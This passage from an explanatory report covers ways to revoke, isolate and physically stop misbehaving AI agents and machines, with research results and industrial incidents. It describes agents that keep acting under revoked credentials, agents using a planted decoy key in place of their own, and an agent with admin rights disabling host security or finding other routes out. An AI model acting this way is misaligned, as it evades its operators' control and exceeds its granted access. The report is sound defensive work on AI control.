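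The result was identical in 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. The share of calls that got through, about half, reflects how the researchers divided the calls between gateways, not how often such faults happen in practice.

In a smaller test, a live agent chose its own actions on ten file and database tasks, each run twice. When revocation worked, the agent made 31 further calls, and the gateways refused them all. With the fault, it made 344 further calls, which all went through, and 145 of them changed something. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a weak model by late-2026 standards, and few runs completed their task. The test still shows an agent continuing to work under authority that the issuer's records listed as revoked.

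A second delivery route doesn't necessarily close the gap. Liu and colleagues found that a receiver could also obtain revocations by polling, or asking the sender at intervals for pending notices. But once the receiver acknowledges a notice, the notice is no longer pending, and polling won't return it again. Operators therefore need confirmation from the gateways themselves. A simple check is to send each service a harmless request using the revoked key and see whether the service refuses it.

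### Sub-agents and derived tokens

An agent that hands part of its task to another agent usually hands over some authority too. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that a delegated agent can continue after its parent's plan has changed, and that a cached result can remain after access to its source is lost. Revocation cannot take back information the agent has already read.

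How far a revocation reaches depends on how the sub-agent got its token. In an online exchange, the parent agent asks the issuer for a narrower token on the sub-agent's behalf. The issuer then has a record of every token, but each exchange adds a delay. Some newer formats, such as Biscuits and Macaroons, let the holder make a narrower token without contacting the issuer. That suits agents that delegate often and across companies, but the issuer may not know which tokens exist. South finds no clear and immediate way to pass a user's revocation of the first agent's access down a chain of such tokens, and calls the problem largely unsolved.

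Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose checking the whole chain of grants each time a token is used. In their example, a traveller gives a coordinating agent a $5,000 holiday budget, and the coordinator passes $1,500 of it to a flight-booking agent. The service checks every grant from the traveller downwards before accepting a booking, so revoking the coordinator's grant acts as an emergency stop for all the agents beneath it. This check has to be done online, because revocation is "extremely hard or even impossible" if the service validates tokens purely offline. Subramanian and Sengupta consider the added delay acceptable in most cases. Their paper is a design proposal and doesn't measure how fast the stop would work.

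Giving each agent its own identity makes it possible to revoke one agent's access without affecting the others. In *Optional Traps* (2026), researchers had a group of AI agents attack a test system containing a decoy key, and the system revoked the access of any agent that used the key. In one run, it caught three agents and denied their 58 later requests, while the other agents kept their access.

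Zhou and Zhang describe another approach, in which an intermediary holds the credentials, checks each of the agent's requests and makes the call itself. The agent has no key to copy or pass on, and the operator can cut it off at the intermediary without waiting for outside services. This works only if the agent has no other route to those services.

Revoking an agent's current credentials may also leave its registration in place, so the agent can sign in again and obtain new ones. South therefore separates revocation from de-provisioning, which permanently removes the agent's identity and all its permissions from every connected system. De-provisioning is right for an agent known to be compromised. If the alarm may be false, disabling the identity first makes more sense, because restoring a deleted identity means rebuilding its permissions in each system.

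### A fence at the service that accepts the effect

Even if every service refuses the old key, work that the agent submitted earlier may no longer need a key. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) constructs an example in which a remote worker program carries out jobs for two independent principals, A and B. An agent acting under A's authority puts a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The operator then cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees its process exit. Despite these usual signs of a successful stop, the worker can still turn the reservation into a completed transaction, because the queue has already accepted the message.

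Deleting the worker would prevent that, but it would also stop B's legitimate jobs. Leaving the worker alone could let A's job continue under B's permission. Zhu and Wang's protocol is meant to avoid both problems.

Each grant of authority carries a version number, called an epoch. In the first step, the "cut", the issuer retires A's current epoch so that nobody can create or extend authority under it. Each service that can produce an effect then installs a "fence", which means it checks each action at the moment of acceptance and refuses any that relies on the retired epoch. Actions accepted before the fence stand, but the service must list each one with a receipt. The worker may finish a job for B if B's authority alone is sufficient and the system explicitly reauthorizes the job under it. A job that needed authority from both A and B stops.

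In the payments example, a fence at the payment program would have blocked Payment B, which was still in the queue. Payment C would have gone ahead because the bank had already accepted it, but it would have appeared on a list of things to reverse. Khan's gate, described earlier, also blocks late actions from a cancelled run. Zhu and Wang add a way to account for work spread across several providers, including messages in transit between them.

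The protocol reports one of three results. "Quiescent" means that the retired authority can produce no new effect at any registered service. "Not quiescent" means that some known work is still live. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing, perhaps because a provider can't install a fence or list its pending jobs. A timeout never changes either of the last two results to "quiescent".

Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 17 cases, and all 17 came out as specified in advance. The most informative cases compare what happens to an action that was already scheduled when the operator intervened:

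| Intervention | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | The late action took effect in both |
| Cut without a fence | 1 | The late action took effect |
| Cut and fence | 2 | The service refused the late action in both |
| Cut and fence, then a restart | 1 | The service refused it |
| Cut and fence, with a process still using old data | 1 | The service refused it |

A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 deliberately falsified records. This is good evidence that the fence, rather than the cancellation or the cut, blocks the late action. The evidence about deployment is weak, because the tests used no outside provider and the "effects" were inert records rather than changes in a real queue, bank or cloud service. An operator also can't install a fence in somebody else's system, so until providers offer one, the correct answer for many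 of them would be "indeterminate".

### Revoking too much

Fast revocation is harmful if it cuts off the wrong key holder. In another run of *Optional Traps*, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened a debugging page, found the decoy, used it instead of its own key, and lost its access. The trap was built on the assumption that only an attacker would use a leaked key.

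DigiCert's mass revocation of July 2024, mentioned earlier, shows how hard it is to revoke many certificates quickly. To prove control of a website's domain, a customer could place a random value in the domain's public records. One version of this method required an underscore before the value so that it could never match a real domain name. DigiCert (2024) explains that one path through its rebuilt software neither added the underscore nor checked for it. The error affected about 0.4% of the relevant validations. DigiCert called the odds of such a match "practically negligible", but industry rules, which exempt short-lived certificates, required revocation within 24 hours regardless of the risk.

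According to the discussion on Mozilla Bugzilla, about 20 hours passed between DigiCert's preliminary report and its notice to customers that it would revoke their certificates, partly because the team with access to the certificate database was not readily available. Some customers mistook the warning email for phishing, and others never saw it. After DigiCert allowed one customer a delay, many more claimed exceptional circumstances. Staff could not identify the genuine claims in time, so they postponed revocation for everyone who had not confirmed a replacement. DigiCert blamed the delay mainly on customers who replaced certificates by hand, although some with automated systems could not meet the 24-hour deadline either.

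One critic in the discussion argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything first and told customers afterwards, leaving no time for requests or lawsuits. Google's Chrome team worried about delays becoming routine, but agreed that these customers faced real difficulties. Revoking first is a sound policy when an attacker is using the key, because the attacker keeps access during any notice period. It is much harder to defend for a missing underscore, because revocation was far more likely to cause harm than the error was.

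An operator of AI agents can prepare to revoke keys by keeping a list of the programs that use each key and rehearsing how to replace them. If a key is merely suspect, the operator can issue new keys, move legitimate users to them and then revoke the old one. In an attack there is no time to move users first, but the list still shows which programs will break.

### When a device cannot reach the status service

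Suppose that each warehouse robot checks with a status service that the planner's certificate is still valid before it accepts a new stretch of route, and that the warehouse loses its internet connection. If the robots refuse unverified orders, they will finish their current stretches and halt, leaving the whole fleet idle even though the certificate is probably fine. Accepting those orders would keep the fleet working, but it would also let in orders from an intruder who has stolen the planner's key and might have cut the connection to prevent the check. Liu and colleagues note that no protocol can guarantee that a revocation reaches an unreachable gateway, so better software can't remove the dilemma.

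The designer has to decide in advance whether the device should refuse a sender's commands, and the decision depends on the device's safe state. Refusing is reasonable for a robot that can stand on a level floor for days. A ventilator must keep running, but it can refuse new remote settings and continue on its last ones. Shutting down the machine is a separate decision, and many devices only need to refuse the commands.

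Designers can also limit how long the system is exposed. A robot might rely on the status service's last good answer for 15 minutes, then accept only low-risk commands such as returning to its dock. Short-lived credentials have a similar effect without a status service. Zhu and Wang mention credentials that lapse unless a controller keeps renewing them. The device then needs a trustworthy clock, because an intruder who sets the clock back can revive an expired credential. Their protocol therefore accepts expiry as evidence of a stop only if the time source is authenticated.

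Stop commands need a different rule from other commands. A robot that rejects every command it can't verify will also reject a supervisor's stop command during an outage, when the supervisor may most need it. It is usually safer for the robot to obey a stop command from any sender whose certificate was valid at the last check, even if this causes an occasional unnecessary stop.

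## What does network isolation cut off, and what keeps running inside?

Network isolation deliberately causes the same kind of outage that cut off the warehouse robots from the status service. New commands stop arriving, but programs and machines inside the isolated network keep working with the data, credentials and commands they already have, and the operator may no longer be able to monitor them. How much continues depends on where the operator cuts the connection and what each machine does when commands stop arriving.

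### Five degrees of isolation

| Degree | Where the rule or cut is | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Block one destination | A firewall, which filters traffic | Traffic to every other address |
| Deny outbound traffic by default | A firewall, or the cloud provider's network rules | Traffic to the destinations on an approved list |
| Quarantine one computer | The switch it plugs into, the hypervisor, or security software on the computer | All its programs, and a management channel for staff |
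| Separate a segment (a group of machines on one part of the network) | The router or firewall between that segment and the rest | All traffic among the machines inside |
| Unplug the site | The cables and radio links that leave the site | All traffic inside the site, and any outside link that nobody remembered |

Blocking one destination disrupts the least. If an agent is copying a database to an outside address, the firewall can refuse connections to that address, but the agent may find another. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre with agencies from six other countries, describes a similar measure for suppliers. A plant that learns of a break-in at one supplier can suspend that supplier's remote access and leave the others connected. This works only if the plant has already given each supplier a separate,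 controlled route.

If outbound traffic is denied by default, the operator doesn't have to guess which address the system will contact next, but somebody has to draw up the list of approved addresses and keep it current. NCSC also advises that connections between an industrial network and the outside should always start from the inside, so that intruders find no open port. That advice does little against a misbehaving agent, which is already inside and can start its own connections unless an outbound rule blocks them.

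A filter can also block messages based on their content. NCSC describes deep packet inspection, in which a device inspects each message to distinguish commands that read a value from commands that change one. An operator could use this to let a suspect planner keep monitoring a plant while blocking its commands that would change values. If the traffic is encrypted, however, the inspecting device has to decrypt it, and an intruder who takes over that device can read or alter everything that passes through.

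A new firewall rule may not cut connections that are already open. Many firewalls check their rules only when a connection opens, then keep a record of the connections they have admitted. With these firewalls, the operator also has to clear the existing connections, or a transfer in progress may finish.

Operators can arrange these measures in steps. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre, gives an example for a fictitious electricity transmission company, in guidance it published jointly with CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency. The company takes five steps as the threat grows:

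1. It stops remote workers from reaching the control systems.
2. It stops staff in its own buildings from reaching them remotely.
3. It cuts every connection between the control systems and other networks.
4. It cuts the less important connections to other companies' control systems.
5. It isolates its vital systems completely.

The guidance tells companies to decide in advance what will trigger each step. It also says they must build the capability for the fifth step, even if they expect to use it rarely, because an operator who has practised only the first two steps may find that the plant can't run after the fifth.

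### Why the barrier should be outside the machine

Security software on a computer can often cut it off from the network within seconds, but any person or AI agent with administrator rights on that computer may be able to switch the software off. The NCSC therefore treats firewalls on individual devices as the last line of defence, behind barriers elsewhere in the network.

A network rule on the machine itself is more useful against a program with few privileges. In the stronger version of Khan's gate, the Linux kernel blocked the agent's tools from most network addresses, using rules that an ordinary tool can't change. If the agent might control the whole computer, the barrier has to be on equipment the agent can't administer. That could be the switch a physical computer plugs into, or the hypervisor that runs a virtual machine.

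Network equipment has a similar weakness. Many companies divide their networks into virtual local area networks, or VLANs, which share switches and are kept apart by configuration. An intruder who can change the configuration can reconnect them. ASD's ACSC calls VLANs and similar controls "minimally effective" for separating vital systems from the rest and accepts them only as an interim measure. It has the same reservation about software that configures a whole network from one place, since an adversary could exploit the layer between an administrator's policy and the settings on each device.

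The alternative is physical separation, in which vital systems share no switches, routers or computers with other networks. ASD's ACSC distinguishes this from isolation, which is the ability to disconnect and keep operating. A factory with entirely separate equipment still can't isolate itself if its machines need a daily production file from head office.

Physical separation isn't possible everywhere. A water company with pumping stations across a region may have to use a telephone company's lines. ASD's ACSC tells such operators to treat those lines as hostile and to encrypt the traffic with a dedicated device at each end. Encryption protects the messages from being read or altered, but the pumping stations still lose contact if the line fails.

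After cutting the connection, the operator has to check that it stays cut. ASD's ACSC recommends regularly trying to reach each side from the other, with an alert if an attempt succeeds, and inspecting the tables that routers use to direct traffic. Isolation can fail days later because a technician reconnects a cable to finish another job.

### What isolation leaves running

An isolated system often keeps a few connections to services it shares with the rest of the company. ASD's ACSC lists the usual ones, including login systems, name look-up, clocks, certificates, backups and shared storage. A service that stores information or does work for its users can become an indirect way out, because it has connections that the isolated system lacks. Blocking the service closes that route but may also stop the plant, for example if nobody can log in to the controls. The lasting solution is to build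 separate copies of these services inside the boundary before an incident. ASD's ACSC recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing only some of them may miss a dependency.

Local computation continues too. A quarantined agent can still delete files, use up its computer's processing power or continue a plan. The malicious program in NIST's 2012 example began destroying data when it lost contact. If the operator isolates a whole network segment, the agent can still send commands to every machine inside it. An agent running on a server in the warehouse would keep directing the robots after the operator disconnected the building from the internet.

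Physical equipment often needs no outside instructions. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes pipelines and power grids in which a control centre supervises the whole system, but controllers at each remote site run the local valves and switches. Some of these controllers have their own programs and act without the control centre. This helps when a storm cuts the line, but it also means that network isolation may not stop a local controller that is faulty or has been taken over by an intruder. The guide is still the current edition, although NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) began a revision in January.

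### What the operator can no longer see or stop

Cutting the agent's connections can also cut the operator's. In one of NIST's hypothetical examples, a power company loses the microwave link it uses to monitor and control its grid. Without that link, a large generating unit goes offline and a substation loses power. The imbalance spreads and causes blackouts across a wide area, which disrupt refineries and water treatment. The example shows how a loss of communication alone could do serious harm in a system whose parts depend on each other from moment to moment.

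Stop commands and revocations also travel over the network, so a gateway that an operator has cut off may keep accepting a revoked agent, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. If there is time, the operator should first revoke the keys and send the stop command, confirm both have taken effect, and then isolate the system. Otherwise, somebody may have to go to the machine.

Operators can keep watching an isolated system through a data diode, a hardware device that lets data flow in only one direction. NCSC describes a site that sends its readings out through a diode and cuts every other connection, so that staff can see the plant but nothing outside can send it commands. It advises extra checks that the readings stay within their expected range, presumably because a compromised system can send false ones. The operator can't send a stop command in through the diode either. A badly installed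 diode can also interfere with the plant, because many programs expect a reply to each message, and ASD's ACSC warns that a diode can drop those exchanges.

Systems that stay isolated for a long time also miss software updates, and staff start carrying data in and out on memory sticks, which can bring in malicious software. ASD's ACSC points out that the computers used to scan those sticks may also be out of date.

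### When the commands stop arriving

A machine that receives commands over a network needs a rule for what to do when they stop arriving. The simplest rule is to hold the last output, so a valve that was 40% open stays 40% open. This is often right for a short interruption because the process continues undisturbed, but it can be dangerous during a longer one. If a tank has room for 3,000 more litres and the valve admits 200 litres a minute, the tank overflows after 15 minutes.

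The other common rule is to move to a preset output. Engineers choose a preset that should leave the process in a safe state, so a fuel valve usually closes and a cooling valve usually opens. Because they choose it in advance, it may not suit the situation in which the signal is lost.

A watchdog detects when the controller's signal has stopped, so that the machine can apply its preset. The controller regularly sends a signal, often called a heartbeat, that restarts a timer in the machine. If the timer runs out, the machine takes the preset action. A machine without a watchdog may hold its last output indefinitely.

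A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 0.75 metres during a half-second timeout and 7.5 metres during a five-second one before it begins to brake. With the shorter timeout, however, the robot would make many spurious stops, because a wireless network may often lose half a second of messages. The warehouse robots are limited by distance, since the VDA interface lets them continue only to the end of the released route.

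Which failures a watchdog detects also depends on which program sends the heartbeat. If a separate communications program sends it, the heartbeat can continue after the planner crashes, and the watchdog will not trigger. If the planner sends it, a crash will trigger the watchdog, but dangerous orders from a running planner will not, because a watchdog detects only a missing signal. A watchdog helps with containment by physically stopping the machine when an operator cuts the network, provided that a stop is the preset action.

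The machine detects much the same loss of connection whether its controller is killed or its cable is cut. The operating system may close the connection more tidily when a program dies, but neither event carries any information about the cause. The machine therefore can't respond differently to an operator's deliberate termination, a digger cutting the cable, or an attacker jamming the radio to trigger the preset. The preset has to be acceptable in all of these cases.

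### A drone, an industrial drive and a driverless car

A drone's flight controller keeps it stable using onboard sensors, and the radio link carries only the pilot's commands. If the link fails, the drone can't safely hold its last output, because with a fixed tilt and throttle it would drift away on the wind. A typical small drone hovers briefly, then climbs to a set height, flies back to its take-off point and lands. The owner can usually choose an immediate landing instead, which avoids the risk of hitting a crane or running out of charge on the way home but is a poor choice over water or a crowd. An operator who cuts the link to a misbehaving drone should expect it to keep flying for some minutes, and cutting the link may achieve nothing if the fault is in the flight controller.

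Industrial drives, the electronic units that control motor speed, commonly let the engineer choose whether the motor coasts to rest, slows under control, continues at its last speed or changes to a preset speed when the network signal is lost. The right choice depends on the load. A conveyor can stop, but a fan that clears smoke from a tunnel should probably keep turning, and a hoist needs a brake that grips before the motor stops holding the load. When the network is cut, one drive may therefore stop its motor while an identical drive in the same building keeps its motor running, and the operator can't know which will stop without a record of their settings.

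In a driverless car, the computer that steers and brakes is in the vehicle, and the network supplies destinations, map updates and advice from remote staff. A car that loses its connection can often finish the journey or find a place to pull over, depending on how the company has programmed it. Network isolation is therefore a weak way to stop a car whose own computer is at fault. Killing that computer has a very different effect from cutting the network, unlike in systems where the two have similar results, because a car that loses its driving computer in traffic has nothing to steer it unless a backup system takes over.

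In all three machines, software usually carries out the response to a loss of communication. An emergency stop wired directly into the machine doesn't depend on the network or on that software.

### Separating a plant from its offices

Industrial plants have long separated the computers that monitor and control physical processes, known as operational technology (OT), from office information technology (IT). This is standard practice because email and web browsing expose office computers to attack every day. CISA's May 2025 fact sheet, *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, recommends a buffer zone between the two. Plant data passes through this zone to the business systems, and office computers have no direct connection to the controls.

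Closing a network barrier is of limited use if it stops the plant from working. NCSC asks designers to consider, before they add any connection, whether an outage in a business system could shut down an industrial process. A plant that can make its product but can't label, invoice or ship it will stop once the warehouse is full. ASD's ACSC tells operators to identify first the systems that a critical service can't run without, and then the customers that other people's safety depends on. The operator works out how much power or water those customers need and makes sure the isolated plant can supply it.

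The same fact sheet advises operators to practise running their plants by hand. Manual operation requires people who know how to do it and a plan they can read when the computers are off, so ASD's ACSC recommends keeping a printed copy. Contracts matter as well, because a supplier who normally repairs equipment remotely may have to send an engineer to the site.

NIST notes that people may be unable to meet the timing a process needs, which makes automatic controllers necessary. In such plants, the practical aim is to keep the local controllers running inside the isolated network and replace only the supervision that came from outside. The warehouse would be an easier case because forklift drivers with printed lists could move the most urgent pallets, though they would move far fewer pallets overall.

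### Norsk Hydro, Colonial Pipeline and Jaguar Land Rover

Three companies under attack from criminals had to decide how much to disconnect. Each attack shows what a company can lose through its own protective measures, although none involved a misbehaving AI agent.

On 19 March 2019 the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro found that ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment, was spreading through its computers around the world. The company isolated its plants, switched to manual operation where it could, and refused to pay. Its smelters kept running with more manual work than usual. The factories that shape aluminium to customers' orders were disrupted much more because they relied on order data that the attack had made unavailable. Hydro estimated the cost for the first half of 2019 at 550 to 650 million kroner (roughly $65 million to $75 million). The estimate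 doesn't separate losses caused by the attack from those caused by the isolation, but Hydro would probably have lost much of the money even without disconnecting anything, because the ransomware had already disabled many of its computers.

Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, discovered ransomware in its business computers on 7 May 2021. Nobody had found it in the systems that control the pipeline, but the company stopped the pipeline to keep the infection from reaching them, and restarted it on 12 May. Meanwhile, filling stations across the south-east ran out of fuel, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, of which US authorities later recovered around $2.3 million. The attack led to the ransom and the cost of repairing the business computers, while the precautionary shutdown led to the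 shortages. The shutdown was not clearly a mistake, because the company could not quickly rule out a spread to the controls, and an attacker in control of a fuel pipeline might have done far worse.

The largest loss was at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). In its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), dated 2 September, JLR announced that it had responded to an attack by "proactively shutting down our systems", and that production and sales were severely disrupted. The shutdown covered all of JLR's systems worldwide, and factories began to reopen in phases on 8 October (JLR, 2025). JLR's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) calls the shutdown a precaution and says production returned to normal in mid-November. The shutdown was a much broader measure than network isolation because it stopped the systems themselves.

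JLR's accounts partly separate the cost of responding to the attack from the cost of lost production. The company recorded £196 million of cyber-related costs for July to September 2025, which is the closest available figure for the cost of the response. As DIGIT reports, this excludes lost sales and extra engineering costs, and JLR gave no detailed breakdown.

The cost of not making cars was much larger, but harder to isolate. Before tax and exceptional items, JLR lost £485 million in that quarter, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier. JLR (2026) reports a loss of £310 million in the next quarter, compared with a profit of £523 million a year earlier. Together, the two results were about £1.7 billion worse than the year before. JLR attributes part of that decline to US tariffs, a weaker Chinese market and the planned end of older Jaguar models. It recovered some of the lost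 sales later, because dealers had run down their stocks and the order book had grown during the stoppage. For the full year, JLR (2026) reports a profit of £14 million on the same measure.

Other businesses suffered too. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit funded by the insurance industry, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations. Hallam (2025) reports in *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* that the centre attributed the vast majority of this to lost production at JLR and its suppliers. The affected factories normally made about 1,000 vehicles a day together, and some small suppliers had almost no customers besides JLR.

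That estimate deserves some caution. Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion* (2025) says it was based on public financial and sales data, not confirmed figures on JLR's operations. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* gives a modelled range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and says the centre expected that full production might not return until January 2026. Full production returned about six weeks sooner, so the true cost may be towards the lower end of that range.

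Even an exact total would not show how much the shutdown added, because the Cyber Monitoring Centre did not know whether the attack had reached the factories' control systems. If it had, the production lines might have stopped whatever JLR decided, and the lost output would count mainly as damage from the attack. Otherwise, a company with separate factory networks might have kept some lines running while it repaired its office systems. The centre recommended that companies divide their systems in this way, so that an intrusion in one part is less likely to halt physical work in another.

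## When is disconnecting the actuators safe, and when does it cause harm?

Disconnecting the actuators works even when a machine's own controller is at fault, whereas cutting the network leaves that controller running the motors. Disconnection is safe if the machine can come to rest where it is and stay there without power, and if nothing it holds, cools or carries depends on that power. Many machines meet only some of these conditions, so engineers choose which parts lose power and whether the machine brakes first.

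### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. In a category 0 stop, the actuators lose power immediately. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial drives, calls this an uncontrolled stop, because the machine coasts until friction or a mechanical brake halts it. In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the machine under power, then lose power once it has stopped. A category 2 stop also brakes under power, but the power stays on afterwards so the motors can hold their position.

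Another standard, IEC 61800-5-2, defines safety functions that manufacturers build into the drives. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* matches three of them to the stop categories.

| Category | How the machine stops | Motor power afterwards | Drive function | Allowed as an emergency stop under IEC 60204-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It coasts, or a mechanical brake halts it | Off | Safe torque off (STO) | Yes |
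| 1 | The motors brake it | Off | Safe stop 1 (SS1) | Yes |
| 2 | The motors brake it | On | Safe stop 2 (SS2) | No |

*Stop Categories*, a guide for machine designers, confirms that IEC 60204-1 limits emergency stops to categories 0 and 1. After a category 2 stop, only the drive's electronics keep the motor still, and a fault in them could move the machine while somebody is reaching into it. People press an emergency stop when they don't know what has gone wrong, so their safety shouldn't depend on electronics that may have caused the problem. Canada's standard, CSA C22.2 No. 301, however, permits category 2 for emergency stops.

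The same guide recommends category 2 as an ordinary stop for machines with devices that need power to stay safe, such as a magnet that holds a steel plate. The emergency stop still has to remove power from the motors, but the designer can give the magnet its own supply that stays on.

### Safe torque off, safe stop 1 and the maintenance switch

An electronic drive turns a motor by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second, which produces a rotating magnetic field. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals, so the field collapses and the motor can't produce torque, even though the drive still has power. According to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, this achieves a category 0 stop without external power switches, which lowers the cost and shortens the response time. The company adds that the function is meant to prevent an unintended start and does not itself stop a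 motor that is already turning.

Safe stop 1 (SS1) makes the drive brake the motor, then applies safe torque off. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* lists two versions, SS1-r and SS1-t, both of which count as category 1. SS1-r monitors the motor as it slows and removes the torque early if the braking goes wrong. SS1-t only waits for a timer to expire before removing the torque. Suppose a robot moving at 2 metres per second has an SS1-t timer of 1.5 seconds, and its drive fails to brake. The robot travels 3 metres at full speed before the torque is removed, then coasts. A designer who chooses SS1-t has to allow enough stopping distance for that failure.

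Neither function makes the wiring safe to touch. Schneider Electric warns that the mains voltage and the voltage on the drive's internal supply are still present after safe torque off. Lenze, another drive manufacturer, warns that the function does not electrically isolate the motor and is no substitute for a repair switch. Before working on the wiring, a technician has to open a disconnecting switch, lock it open, wait for the drive's capacitors to discharge and measure that the voltage has gone. This takes minutes, which is too slow for an emergency response, but it is still necessary before anybody opens the electrical cabinet of a misbehaving robot that was stopped with safe torque off.

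Cutting power to the motors is the simplest way to protect someone who has to reach into a machine, but DGUV, the German accident insurance organisation, points out that this is often impossible, because people must sometimes clear faults or set up a machine while it runs. Drives therefore offer a "safely limited speed" function, which could also partially contain an autonomous system. A robot limited to 0.25 metres per second can still move out of a fire exit under a technician's control, and if it then loses power it coasts a few centimetres.

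### How far a machine travels before it stops

A machine moving at speed *v* and slowing at a steady rate *a* stops in *v/a* seconds and *v²/2a* metres. A warehouse robot moving at 2 m/s needs 4 seconds and 4 metres to stop if it coasts, slowing at 0.5 m/s², but 1 second and 1 metre if its brakes slow it at 2 m/s². Cutting the power immediately can therefore leave the robot moving for longer than braking it under power would, so a category 1 stop is often safer for a moving vehicle whose drive still works.

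Coasting distance rises with the square of speed, so halving the robot's speed cuts it from 4 metres to 1. Slopes matter even more. On a ramp that drops 5 centimetres in every metre, gravity accelerates the robot at about 0.49 m/s², which almost cancels the 0.5 m/s² deceleration from friction. A robot that lost power there would barely slow before reaching the bottom. With its brakes on, it would stop in about 1.3 metres.

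The designer has to find the strongest braking that the load can withstand. At 4 m/s² the robot would stop in half a metre, but a pallet might slide off its forks.

People also move while a machine is stopping. ISO 13855 gives the distance that must separate a hazard from a safeguard such as a light curtain, which stops the machine when somebody breaks a beam. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* sets out the formula in the current edition, from 2024:

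*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*

*S* is the separation distance, *K* is the speed at which a person approaches, and *T* is the total time from detection until the dangerous movement ends. *D*<sub>DS</sub> allows for the distance a person can reach past the safeguard before it detects them. Earlier editions called this *C*. Controls, Drives & Automation explains that designers now calculate it from the ways a person can reach over, through or under the detection field. *Z* adds supplements for the application.

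Designers commonly take *K* as 1.6 metres per second for a person walking. If a press needs 0.5 seconds to stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the light curtain must stand at least 0.8 metres from the press, plus the two allowances. A network that delays the stop signal by 0.2 seconds adds another 0.32 metres. The designer has to use the longest delay the network can produce, because a distance based on the average delay would be too short whenever the delay is longer than average.

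A moving robot approaches the person as well. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024) lists a calculation of "dynamic separation distance" for mobile machines among the changes in the new edition. The simplified figures below show why this calculation matters. They assume a person walks straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second without noticing it, and leave out the allowances *D*<sub>DS</sub> and *Z*.

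| Robot at 2 m/s | Time until still | Robot's travel | Person's travel | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at once | 1.0 s | 1.0 m | 1.6 m | 2.6 m |
| Brakes after 0.5 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 m | 2.4 m | 4.4 m |
| Brakes after 0.7 s (with network delay) | 1.7 s | 2.4 m | 2.7 m | 5.1 m |
| Coasts after 0.5 s | 4.5 s | 5.0 m | 7.2 m | 12.2 m |

The 0.2-second network delay adds about 0.7 metres to the required gap here, more than twice what it adds with a fixed press. Coasting nearly triples the gap, and few warehouse aisles have 12 clear metres. A robot that works among people therefore needs its own sensors and brakes, whatever the remote operator can do.

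### Loads, pressure, grip and cooling

Distance calculations don't cover every hazard that a loss of power can create. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) excludes falls under gravity and the failure of mechanical parts from the scope of ISO 13855. Even if a designer has placed every light curtain correctly, a suspended load may still fall on someone when the power is cut.

Safe torque off can let a suspended load fall, because it removes the torque the motor needs to hold the load up. The usual remedy is a brake that electricity holds open and a spring closes when the power fails. The brake takes time to grip, and during a delay of 0.2 seconds a freely falling load drops about 20 centimetres and reaches 2 metres per second, although friction and the weight of the gears usually slow it. In a planned stop, the controller can close the brake before removing the torque. Schneider Electric's *Requirements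 for Using the Safety-Related Function STO* tells designers not to rely on a motor's internal holding brake for safety and to fit a certified external one.

**Stored pressure and charge.** Switching off the electricity does not by itself release the compressed air already in a cylinder, which can push the piston out when a technician loosens a fitting. A valve that opens on loss of power can vent the air. But if the air was holding up a load, venting drops it, so the load also needs a mechanical prop or a valve that traps air in the cylinder. Capacitors can also stay charged after the power is off. Resistors can drain them, but the technician still has to wait and measure the voltage.

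A robot that lifts boxes by suction drops them when its vacuum pump stops. A non-return valve with a small vacuum reservoir can hold a box for a while, and a gripper held closed by springs can hold it indefinitely. But if a spring-closed gripper has caught somebody's hand, cutting the power keeps the hand trapped. Similarly, a robot arm with spring-closed brakes can keep a person pinned against a wall. Both need a manual release that works without power, and staff need to know where it is.

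Cutting power to every pump in a chemical plant can cause harm, because the cooling stops while heat-producing reactions continue. These reactions speed up as they warm. If the mixture heats by 1°C a minute at first, and that rate doubles with every 10°C, a safety margin of 20°C lasts about 11 minutes instead of 20. The plant should therefore stop the pump that feeds in fresh chemicals and keep the cooling and the stirrer running on a backup supply. Where the backup supply could also fail, engineers may add a tank of coolant that drains in by gravity, or a chemical that stops the reaction.

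A single "off" button that disconnects every actuator is dangerous in such a plant. The button should switch different actuators to different states, and an engineer who understands the process has to choose those states before the plant runs.

### Where should a driverless car stop?

A car's actuators also need to be disconnected selectively. If the motor loses torque at 30 miles an hour and nothing applies the brakes, the car might roll for 300 metres. If the steering and brakes lose power too, it may hit something on the way. Even if the car stops safely, it can cause a crash by standing in a traffic lane.

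Regulators have dealt with this by defining a minimal risk condition. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles, defines it as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle reaches this state by performing a minimal risk manoeuvre.

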